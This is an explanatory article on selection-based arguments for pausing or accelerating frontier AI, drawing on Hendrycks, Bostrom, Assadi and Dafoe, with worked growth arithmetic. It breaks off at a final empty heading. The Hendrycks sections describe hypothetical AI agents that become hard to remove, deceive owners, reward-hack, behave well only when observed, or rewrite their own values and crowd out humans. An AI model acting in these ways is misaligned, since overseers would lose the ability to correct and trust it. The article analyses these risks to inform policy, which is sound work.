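# Selection-based arguments for pausing and for accelerating frontier AI

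## Selection, competing AIs and the speed of development

Selection-based arguments about AI policy concern how fast companies and governments should develop frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. They share the premise that AI systems will compete for customers, money and computing power, and that the systems that become common as a result may not be the ones anybody would have picked. Some who accept this premise want development to slow or stop until laws, treaties and agencies can restrain the competition. Others want a careful developer to go faster, so that it can win the competition and end it before it becomes permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version of the worry in 2004, but most of the writing on it dates from 2023 onwards.

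Nearly all of these writers are concerned with AI agents, which are systems that pursue tasks over many steps with some independence. A firm might run one agent that answers customers and another that fixes software, and it can start a thousand copies of either and delete them the same day. This ease of copying and deleting is a large part of why evolutionary terms have become common.

### What selection requires

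Selection here means a change in which kinds of agent are common, because people or other agents copy, fund or keep some kinds more than others. It does not require genes. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Dan Hendrycks (2023) applied these conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

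Variation arises easily because a developer sells one model to many firms, and each firm adapts it with its own instructions and tools, or by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Hendrycks imagines some firms giving their agents the constraint "don't break the law" and less scrupulous firms giving theirs the constraint "don't get caught breaking the law", though the two kinds of agent would behave alike most of the time.

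Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention, is if anything more reliable in software than in biology, since a copied file is identical to the original. But the condition doesn't require exact copying. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's abilities, and an agent that imitates another picks up some of its behaviour. Even a developer that trains a new model from scratch reuses the architecture, data and training environments that worked last time, so the new model resembles the old one.

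Ordinary commerce makes some AI agents more successful than others. Agents that sell well get more copies and investment, and rivals imitate them, while agents that don't sell are withdrawn. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example from older software. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because pages broke in it and it had a reputation for being slow and insecure, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Microsoft moved to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design had spread into its main rival's product without any browser needing to have goals.

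The three conditions determine whether selection occurs but not which traits it makes common, and most of the disagreement is about those traits. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish agents, and argues for this separately. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the criteria emerge from an open environment and human control erodes. They consider ecosystem scenarios the dangerous kind, because such conditions have reliably produced cheating and parasitism in decades of experiments with self-copying programs. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction and thinks today's AI is firmly in the breeder category. He argues that companies, regulators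 and consumers all want obedient, helpful systems, and that thousands of buyers with different tastes are more like thousands of dog breeders than a wilderness.

### How fast a small difference adds up

Suppose that restrained agents hold 99% of some pool of resources and unrestrained agents hold 1%. "Restrained" can mean anything that costs growth: refusing illegal work, waiting for human approval, declining to mislead a customer. Let the restrained group's resources grow at a continuous rate g and the unrestrained group's at g + d, so that d is the advantage of doing without restraint. After t years the ratio of unrestrained to restrained resources is

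e^(dt) / 99

and the two groups are level when dt = ln 99, or about 4.6. If d is 0.01 a year (a one-point advantage in annual growth), parity comes after ln(99)/0.01, about 460 years. If d is 0.5 a year, it comes after about 9 years. The curve is symmetrical, so after as long again the unrestrained agents hold the 99%.

The common rate g has dropped out of the formula, so slower growth delays parity only to the extent that it shrinks d, the difference between the two groups' rates. A rule that removes the difference, for instance by making everyone wait for the same approvals, keeps the shares at 99 to 1 for as long as it holds, however fast the whole pool grows. Other measures that could be described as slowing down have different effects. Suppose a restrained group grows at 0.5 a year and an unrestrained one at 1.0, so that parity is 9 years away. Subtracting 0.3 from both rates leaves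 the gap at 0.5 and parity still 9 years away, though the economy is much smaller by then. Halving both rates also halves the gap, which moves parity out to about 18 years. If only the restrained group halves its rate, the gap widens to 0.75 and parity arrives in about 6 years.

Cutting the unrestrained agents' starting share a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles the wait.

A formal model by the MIT economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao gives some backing to this and also shows where it is too simple. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study lineages whose members inherit a probability f of taking one of two actions, in an environment where that action succeeds with probability p. All members face the same conditions in a given generation, so a lineage that always took one action would sooner or later die out, and the lineage that grows fastest is the one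 with f equal to p. Any other lineage loses growth, and for small departures the loss per generation is roughly

(f − p)² / 2p(1 − p)

so doubling the departure quadruples the cost. If p is 0.5, a lineage at 0.6 falls behind the best one by about 0.020 per generation, and a best-adapted lineage that starts with 1% of the population would typically need some 225 generations to draw level with it. Against a lineage at 0.7 it would need about 53. If restraint works like a departure of this sort, mild restraint is cheap and heavy restraint is very expensive.

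Those figures are in generations, and Hendrycks stresses that the pace of evolution depends on generations rather than years. 225 generations would take 225 years at one generation a year, but only a little over four years at one a week.

Lo and Zhao prove that selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the favoured type starts out rare. They also prove that this is no longer true once individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, because the common type can then change its behaviour before a rare type outgrows it. This seriously qualifies the 460-year figure, since a developer whose careful agent is losing sales will probably retrain it to act like the one that is winning. Copying could also favour restraint. Some writers assume that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use and so keep their share of resources, an assumption known as strategy-stealing.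 Where it holds, d is close to zero.

The gap d could also be negative. If buyers punish agents that deceive them, as Boudry thinks they do, the unrestrained 1% shrinks and this problem does not arise. The arithmetic shows how much the outcome depends on d, but it does not establish d's size or sign.

### Four policies

People who argue about "slowing AI" often have different measures in mind, and the measures act on different parts of this picture.

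A pause is a stop to the training of more capable models, by one developer or by all of them. It cuts off one supply of new variants. It does not touch the agents that firms have already deployed, and among those selection carries on. Shweta Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the journal that published Müller and colleagues' paper, list five properties that regulators should look for when they ask whether a deployed system can evolve. They ask:

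- whether it can start new instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or add-on weights persist from one instance to the next;
- whether anything rewrites, merges or fine-tunes them;
- whether benchmarks, sales or user engagement decide which versions last;
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud services or other outside systems.

A system can have all five without anyone training a larger model. Rana and Singh cite one agent that revised its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. Firms would therefore keep copying the agents that sell and dropping those that do not, however long a pause lasted. A universal pause might still narrow d if unrestrained users were gaining the most from each new model.

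A slowdown is continued development at a deliberately limited pace. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for one in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted capabilities to advance slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He was worried about a commercial race to the bottom among a few companies, which is ordinary rivalry and can be explained without a theory of long-run selection. Whether a slowdown also helps with selection depends on the gap, as in the three versions above.

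Limits on deployed agents come closer to regulating the selection process itself. Müller and colleagues propose to "gate replication", and according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, they want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be central, absolute and complete. Rana and Singh suggest that no agent be allowed to acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself unsupervised, and that every variant carry a signature its developer can revoke. Capping only the number of agents would not stop selection among them. If the law allowed at most a million, firms could still replace restrained agents with unrestrained ones, and the share of each type would change just as before. A rule about which agents firms may copy, enforced on everyone, would act on d directly.

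Consolidation means that one actor ends up in charge. Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making authority, which might be a state, a treaty body or an AI. The opposite is a multipolar world, where several actors or AIs of comparable power compete and none can overrule the rest. Consolidation removes competition between owners and the pressure it puts on them to drop restraints. It does not by itself guarantee good agents, because the single authority must also control what its agents copy and have goals the rest of humanity can live with. Consolidation is also the only one of the four that someone might try to reach by speeding up AI development.

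### Two opposite conclusions

The argument for slowing development starts from the fact that the treaties, agencies, laws and verification methods that let rivals bind one another usually take years to build. If d is anywhere near 0.5, few years are available, and each new generation of agents may strengthen the unrestrained side. Governments should therefore, the argument goes, hold development back until they can enforce a common rule. In their 2026 *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues add that waiting for proof is the wrong policy, since expert opinion includes the collapse of human society among the possible outcomes. The argument works only if the slowdown covers the actors who matter, narrows the gap or at least doesn't widen it, and somebody uses the time. The last condition is easy to assume. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in Axios' *First look* at a plan to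 delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, to 2040 that delay "gives society more time to prepare". His case rests on a broad list of dangers, from loss of control to mass unemployment, and does not depend on selection.

The argument for speed uses the same arithmetic. Unrestrained agents are easiest to stop while they hold 1%, and a careful actor who holds back alone only brings parity closer. If that actor instead reached superintelligence first, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world, and could then impose everywhere the rule that sets d to zero. This argument depends on more conditions than the argument for slowing does. The careful actor must actually be ahead. Its AI must be aligned despite hurried development, meaning that its goals and conduct match what its principals, or humanity, intend.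 The takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, must be too fast for rivals to catch up. The winner must then use its power as promised, though nobody could force it to. Speed can also intensify the competition it is supposed to end. Amodei, who wants a careful company in the lead but rejects a race to build safe AI first, concedes in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from November 2026, that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

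In late 2026 the public debate is mostly about how much to slow down and who should enforce it. At a panel in November, Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training, and the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He asks instead for legislation that requires outside testing and sets a speed limit on AI that improves itself. His company and OpenAI have each delayed or suspended some of their work. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's leaders want limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, and industry standards that keep companies from losing ground when they take longer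 over safety. The standards are, in effect, aimed at d. Agreement between countries is further off. Washington and Beijing have set up a hotline for AI incidents, but according to the headline of TechRadar's September article *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China described the American companies' call for a slower pace as a "Cold War tactic".

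## Bostrom's case for a single global authority, and three ways to stop competition

Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution*, before any of today's AI systems existed, that only a single world authority could stop harmful selection. He was mainly concerned with uploads, which are human minds scanned and run as software, but he noted that artificial intelligences could copy themselves just as quickly. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*. People who hold this view expect evolution to go on producing things worth having, because it has already led from simple life to minds, language and science.

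Bostrom has two objections. The first is that our long record of progress can't show that progress was likely. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anybody asking about the odds would be living on one of the others and would look back on a long record of progress. The second objection, which takes up the rest of the paper, is that even a dependable trend can end when the conditions behind it change.

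### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

In the scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads compete for work and find that hiring a specialised module often costs less than doing a task themselves. Some buy arithmetic for their accounts or leave their writing to a language module, and some eventually pay a module to make decisions about their own lives. An upload that insists on keeping all its faculties earns less than its rivals and can afford fewer copies of itself.

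The economy might end up as modules trading with modules, richer and more intricate than anything today. Bostrom objects that these modules may not be conscious, in which case nobody in that economy would feel anything. He doesn't object to the loss of biology, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one in a brain. He admits that bundles about the size of a human mind might remain the most efficient, perhaps because a mathematics module works well only with the language module tailored to it, but he sees no compelling reason to count on that.

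In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious, but selection favours those who do nothing except drab, repetitive labour. Humour, love, games and art become rare or vanish.

Bostrom gives two reasons why competition, despite its long history, has not yet stopped people from dancing. First, humans are badly adapted to present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate as much sperm as sperm banks would take, and hardly any man does. Second, humans reproduce slowly, which has let the economy outgrow the population for a couple of centuries. Uploads could reproduce quickly, and they might soon become well adapted too. If their numbers doubled daily, a single upload would have more than 8 billion copies after 33 days, given enough computers to run them. There would not be enough, so incomes would fall until the copies could barely pay their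 own running costs.

Some behaviour that looks useless survives selection because it signals fitness. Peahens prefer an extravagant tail because only a fit peacock can survive with one. Bostrom doubts that signalling would preserve much of this behaviour. Uploaded minds may not court each other, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would prove its qualities with fewer resources than any display. Some wasteful displays are also not worth having, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

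Bostrom calls the agents that keep consciousness and a taste for such activities eudaemonic. They could lose by running out of resources and dying, or by surviving in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. He counts both outcomes as disasters, though whether the second is a disaster depends on how much weight a person gives to resources that could have supported good lives but never did.

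Bostrom thinks there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that selection will work against eudaemonic agents by default. His case for taking control of evolution applies only if it does.

### Why a local remedy would fail

One remedy would be to stop the dangerous kinds of agent from arising. Error-correcting codes can prevent almost all random mutations when minds are copied, but minds also change when they learn, add abilities or merge with other minds, and only a society that stopped changing could rule out surprises from these. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make many copies of themselves. Bostrom would allow laws against the worst cases, such as powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values, but only as a supplement.

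Bostrom prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continued where it was most productive and eudaemonic minds still thrived. He doubts that a free market would do this on its own. Stronger agents might rob weaker ones or lobby for laws that favour themselves. Eudaemonic agents might change their values over the generations. Everyone who wants such minds to exist in the far future also has a reason to let others pay for them.

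A single country could pass the tax, but its economy would grow more slowly. Suppose a bloc with half the world's economy passes it, and its continuous growth rate falls 0.02 a year below everyone else's. Its share drops to a tenth in about 110 years. If uploads or AI agents widen the gap to 0.5, the same drop takes a little over four years. The bloc has stopped selection among minds inside its borders, but selection among states has taken its place. Bostrom adds that governments that foresaw this might abandon the policy early, so the effects of competition could arrive well before any rival overran them.

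Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because an authority with no outside rivals avoids the problem. He also considers a general war over resources, in which some eudaemonic agents might bind themselves permanently to the winning alliance and live safely afterwards. But an alliance that has beaten everyone else and can enforce laws on its members is already a singleton, and he would rather form one without the war.

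The word "only" is justified only if growth turns into power over others. A slow-growing country that nobody could invade might keep its tax forever, although most of the universe's resources would go to its faster-growing rivals.

Bostrom sets no deadline for forming a singleton, but he warns that the long run "may actually be quite short" where uploads reproduce rapidly. He also suggests that a singleton could postpone space colonisation until it had the means to keep its colonies loyal. He treats the question of whether anyone should work towards a singleton now as separate, because a singleton could lower some risks but raise others, including permanent worldwide tyranny.

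Bostrom's reasoning does imply a deadline for forming the authority. It must be strong enough to impose the tax, so it has to form while its supporters still hold most of the power. Fast copying by unrestrained agents brings that deadline closer, and such copying could begin before superintelligence exists.

### A treaty or a machine

Bostrom (2005) later specified, in *What is a Singleton?*, the powers that the single agency at the top of a singleton must have. It must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it must have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

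Bostrom's examples of a single global authority include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can stop, and a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. People living under such an authority could disagree about nearly everything, as citizens of a democracy do. A machine might stay out of sight and enforce only a few background rules.

People who want to slow AI development can cite Bostrom in support of a world body that supervises AI, and people who want a careful developer to hurry can cite him in support of an AI that becomes the global authority itself. To meet his definition, either one must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A treaty that members may leave at a few months' notice cannot do that, and neither can the world's most capable AI if a rival state could still bomb the data centres that run it.

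Bostrom's view of how a singleton should form gives some support to the treaty side. An actor with a decisive technological lead might harm everyone else or seize enormous resources, and he thinks a singleton formed before anyone gains such a lead could share the benefits more fairly. He also warns that creating a singleton by force is dangerous when rivals are strong, and that trying to prevent one can be dangerous too.

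Either kind of singleton could turn out badly, and then "all the eggs are in one basket". When a state today adopts ruinous policies, its people can emigrate and its competitors can overtake it. A bad singleton would have no competitors, and its people would have nowhere to go. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

### Value erosion and the spread of farming

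Competition can erode more than consciousness and leisure. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, began with the familiar worry that developers in a race cut corners on safety. That worry doesn't depend on selection. In a model described by UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms want to be first to build human-level AI, and strong competition can make the race riskier. Dafoe, a political scientist, extended the reasoning to any human value that hinders performance. He suggested that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly, and that in the long run it could spread countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. He calls this value erosion and credits Bostrom's paper with discussing it earlier.

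Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that a group with an advantageous practice puts pressure on all the others until they adopt it or lose their resources.

Farming may have spread in this way. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, uses it as the main historical case. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents, so nobody decided on the change, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused it.

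Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A future with competition isn't always evolutionary, since people can set up competition on purpose, as they do with elections. A future can also count as chosen even if very few people chose it. Assadi says humanity would have chosen its future if some group of humans had once decided the goals of the AIs that make and enforce the rules. Preventing an evolutionary future could therefore still lead to a result that most people would hate.

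Modern nuclear policy seems to be a counterexample. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at a cost to their own economies, and competition hasn't forced them to stop. Assadi replies that the present may be unusual, because most people live far above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency, and because change has been too fast for selection to spread the practices that suit any one level of technology.

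### World government, coordination and defence

A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but lead to outcomes nobody wants. To do so, it would need a monopoly on force. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no such power. It can help countries with civilian nuclear power and withhold that help from those it believes are building weapons. Assadi says that if bodies like it gained the power to enforce their decisions directly, they would become a world government.

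The other route is conquest. Industrialisation took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. The 95% figure is generous, because Britain's output grew about seventeenfold relative to everybody else's, and the same multiple would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Reaching 95% requires a factor of about 108. That would take some 94 years if the country's continuous growth rate exceeded everyone else's by 0.05 a year, and a little over nine years if it exceeded theirs by 0.5. Even 95% of world output might not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of the South's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of the South's influence.

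Strong multilateral coordination would leave states independent and let them restrain one another. Assadi borrows the political economist Elinor Ostrom's example of the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Among states, the global campaign against CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also worked without a world government.

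Bigger bargains between states often fail because the states can't trust each other. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed territory accordingly. The favoured country is now stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more. Assadi discusses possible remedies, including large deposits that a cheater forfeits, reliable lie detection for leaders, and robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. As a warning, he cites a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write dishonest software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would look honest to expert judges. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. He is equally wary of the idea that advanced AIs will coordinate easily by showing each other their code, because a neural network may be no more readable than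 a brain.

A strong defensive advantage would remove the need for agreement, because a group that nobody can conquer can live as it likes. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers lacked the ships to reach them. Assadi considers whether space might one day offer similar protection, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. To benefit from this, people would first have to keep up with their rivals, which is a form of strategy-stealing, and then be patient enough to put off living by their values until they were secure.

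### A lower bound, with numbers

Assadi turns the three conditions into a bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He puts no numbers into it. With invented values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. Assadi adjusts for the chance that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AIs seize power first. If that chance were 10%, the figure would fall to about 0.19.

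Making the bound negligible takes a lot of confidence. Someone who kept the 0.6 and the 0.5 would have to be about 97% sure of a world government to bring it down to 1%. Someone who was 80% sure of each remedy, assuming the ones before it had failed, would get 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or just under 1%.

Distrust between great powers is a large part of what prevents a world government, and it would hinder strong treaties too. Dafoe (2022) describes how states with no higher authority above them can renegotiate anything by force, and so fail to build the institutions they need even when they agree on the goal. For example, they agree that nuclear war is bad but still can't cut the world's arsenal to a few hundred warheads. Somebody who gives coordination a 40% chance overall should therefore give it a lower chance if world government has failed. At 20%, the bound rises to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28.

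A bigger assumption is that an evolutionary future is certain if all three remedies are missing. Assadi offers the bound to people who already accept this, and says it is difficult to see how else to prevent such a future. Anyone less sure can multiply the bound by q, the probability of an evolutionary future in a world without any of the three. If q is 0.5, the bound falls from 0.21 to about 0.11.

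There are reasons to put q below 1. Buyers might reward restraint, as Boudry expects, in which case competition would favour agents that people would have picked anyway. Some choices also last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage; Assadi mentions political constitutions and features of the world religions. The value of q depends heavily on the period. Over a million years even a tiny disadvantage in growth becomes overwhelming, so q may be close to 1. Over the next twenty years q could be small unless AI agents make the disadvantage large. A person can therefore accept Assadi's bound for the distant future without seeing it as an emergency.

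The true probability could also be higher than the bound, because a world government might never use its power, or might last a million years and then break up, leaving nearly all of the future to competition.

### The cost of each remedy, and its bearing on speed

Assadi thinks value erosion could plausibly be an existential risk, meaning a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He gives two reasons to hesitate before fighting it. It may be intractable, by which he means that the best effort people can reasonably make would lower the risk little compared with no effort. Also, the people most worried about value erosion tend to believe that competition overrides what leaders decide, and if they are right, they should doubt their own power to prevent it. This is a fair warning, but it is weaker than it seems. The CFC agreement changed the rules for everybody, so nobody had to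 defy competition alone. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on why people don't control the long-run course of the world, is more hopeful and describes the remaining barriers as matters of degree.

His other reason is that a world government may itself do harm. A global totalitarian state could be far more stable than past tyrannies, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with and no rival could take advantage if it stagnated. As a rough illustration using the invented figures above, raising the chance of a world government by ten percentage points lowers the bound by three points (10 × 0.6 × 0.5). If three in ten of those additional world governments became tyrannies as bad as the futures they prevented, the effort would gain nothing. Assadi suggests in a footnote that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

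Bostrom gives no advice on how fast to develop AI, and his remedies favour different speeds. A voluntary world government would probably take decades to build, so its supporters have reason to want a slowdown. Conquest by one country becomes more likely if AI development accelerates suddenly and unevenly, and much less likely if several countries accelerate together. Treaties take time to negotiate, but some of the tools that might make them reliable, such as better lie detection and AI negotiators, would come from further technical progress. Deposits against cheating need no new technology, and governments could start on them now. For defence, the order of inventions matters more than the overall pace. A pause helps if it holds back weapons while protective technology advances, but a general halt gives neither a particular advantage.

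Assadi's remark about rapid technical change is a problem for supporters of a long pause. If rapid change has helped keep selection from settling on the fittest practices, then a pause gives selection more time to work. Farming took thousands of years to spread, but firms can replace AI agents within days, and during a pause they would build all the replacements on the same few models.

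## Hendrycks: natural selection as a reason to restrain AI

Bostrom left open whether selection would work against the things people value. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that among AIs it probably will. He argues in a 2023 paper that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Even if one developer builds considerate agents, another will build less considerate ones that outcompete them.

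Since AIs can easily meet the conditions for selection, Hendrycks asks how strong that selection will be. He expects it to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different AIs, or if firms or countries compete fiercely.

### Firms and armies as selectors

In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, an essay for TIME magazine, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a chief executive whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails. It does this well, so the executive lets it run the whole inbox and later gives it access to bank accounts. After months without an error, the executive checks its work less. Competitors who restrict their AIs more fall behind, so the executive starts giving the assistant open-ended instructions, such as planning a marketing campaign, and ends up with a largely nominal job. Each step makes sense for the firm that takes it, and nobody sets out to breed a dangerous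 AI.

The military version in his paper has higher stakes. Suppose a government thinks that giving its AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, and a 50% chance of winning if it keeps control, but that refusing means certain defeat by an enemy who accepts the risk. If C is the harm from losing control and D the harm from defeat, the expected harm is 0.1C + 0.45D for delegating and D for refusing, so the government delegates whenever C is less than 5.5 times D. Hendrycks points out that people who fight wars often see them as struggles for survival, which makes D very large. If the enemy makes the same calculation and also delegates, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%.

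He also argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching 200 million moves a second under rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing millions of games, became far stronger, but nobody could easily see why it chose its moves. Language models then picked up abilities from text that their developers hadn't planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got bomb-making instructions out of it. These examples are decent evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish AIs, since Deep Blue was safe largely because it could only play chess.

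### Which traits would spread

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has any intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear.

Suppose a firm runs two AI agents that do equally good work. It can switch one off in a second, but the other is so tied into billing and scheduling that removing it would stop work for a week. When the firm cuts costs, it drops the agent that is easy to remove. After many such decisions, most of the surviving agents are hard to remove, even if none of them wants to survive.

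Agents may also spread by seeming more useful than they are. If people reward an AI for answers they believe to be true, they also reward it for repeating their mistakes. Agents that gain influence and resources get more done for their owners, so they attract more work. Hendrycks compares them to businesses that mostly obey the law but steal trade secrets when the theft is lucrative and hard to detect. He thinks this kind of selection has already done harm on social media, where platforms kept and refined the recommendation algorithms that held users' attention and dropped those that didn't.

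Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly enough to include an AI that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless, even if the AI has no idea what a human is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, adds the example of an AI that helps people develop AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. So an agent that does exactly what its owner asked can be selfish. This breadth makes the claim that selection favours selfish AIs easier to accept but less alarming. Employers who replace workers with obedient agents may make society dangerously dependent on AI. But that is weak evidence about whether agents will deceive their owners, which is the trait that matters most if people are to keep control.

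Hendrycks also describes an extreme case he calls fitness convergence. Some AIs may become able to edit their own values, and any that came to value only their own spread would crowd out those that cared about anything else.

### Why kindness might not evolve towards humans

Natural selection has also produced altruism, as when vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that failed to feed or sterile ants work all their lives for the colony. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that most of them would lead AIs to cooperate with each other but not with humans.

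Reciprocity, or helping someone who may return the favour, benefits the helper only while the other party has something to offer. A reputation for helpfulness is also worth little among beings who can't reward it. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and Hendrycks expects highly capable AIs to see us much as we see ravens. Until AIs are that capable, reciprocity should work, because they will need electricity, chips and legal permission that humans control. A slowdown that prolonged this period would therefore be useful, although Hendrycks doesn't make that argument.

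Kin selection favours helping relatives when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks's paper states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion still holds.) Full siblings have an r of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Two copies of the same agent would have an r of 1, so selection would favour helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. For an agent and a human, r is close to zero. Group selection has a similar result, since an all-AI group would outcompete a mixed one unless the humans added something.

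Hendrycks says that anyone who relies on AIs becoming more moral as they become more intelligent must believe that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs which know them will act on them. If each of these had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 34%. He particularly doubts that the moral truths would be good for humans. An AI that wanted to maximise the pleasure in the world might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them.

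These arguments apply to kindness that evolves on its own. Developers can also train AIs to be kind, so Hendrycks has to explain why training and regulation might not be enough.

### Remedies, and what Hendrycks says about speed

Developers shape an AI's motives mainly through its training objective, the score that training pushes it to raise. AIs often find ways to raise the score without doing what the developer wanted. One agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same three targets for points, crashed into other boats, set itself on fire and never finished the course. Even a good objective might reward good behaviour only when the AI is being observed. Volkswagen similarly fitted its cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Hendrycks suggests that an AI could simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for several moral theories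 bargain over what it should do. Each theory would get delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true.

Other safeguards would limit what an agent can do. An artificial conscience is a separate module that blocks any immoral actions an agent is considering. Inspectors, some of them AIs, could search a neural network for signs of deception. Requiring honesty would offer only limited protection, because an agent that mistakenly believes a dangerous plan is safe will honestly report that it is.

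Institutions would have to deal with agents whose makers ignore all this. Hendrycks wants AIs and humans to form a coalition, which he calls an AI Leviathan, against any AI that tries to dominate the rest. The coalition would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the coalition's AI members turned on the humans. He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where deaths in American commercial flight fell by 95% in twenty years. He expects each of these safeguards to have flaws, so he recommends using many of them together.

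Hendrycks ends the paper by recommending more research on AI safety. He also recommends giving AIs no rights for the next several decades and avoiding AIs that can suffer, because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread. Finally, he calls for companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures".

Hendrycks doesn't ask for a pause in either the paper or the TIME essay. In the paper he defends slowing down, but only against people who welcome AIs as humanity's heirs and want to fill the universe with them quickly. He says each year of delay would lose them a few colonised galaxies at worst, which is negligible beside the risk of ruining everything through haste. If a billion galaxies are within reach and a year's delay forfeits five, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of ruin by more than five in a billion. Few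 readers value the future this way, and the argument doesn't indicate when those who do should stop delaying.

In the essay, Hendrycks calls for regulation before anything goes wrong, and for government funding so that safety research progresses as quickly as capabilities research. A government could do both without slowing capabilities. His account of the intensity of selection doesn't settle whether to slow development either. Slower development would make AIs adapt more slowly, but cooperation would reduce competition directly and could do so at any pace of development. Hendrycks has since written about how states might deter one another from racing to superintelligence, and he called for a pause in frontier training in 2026.

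### Do buyers breed helpful agents?

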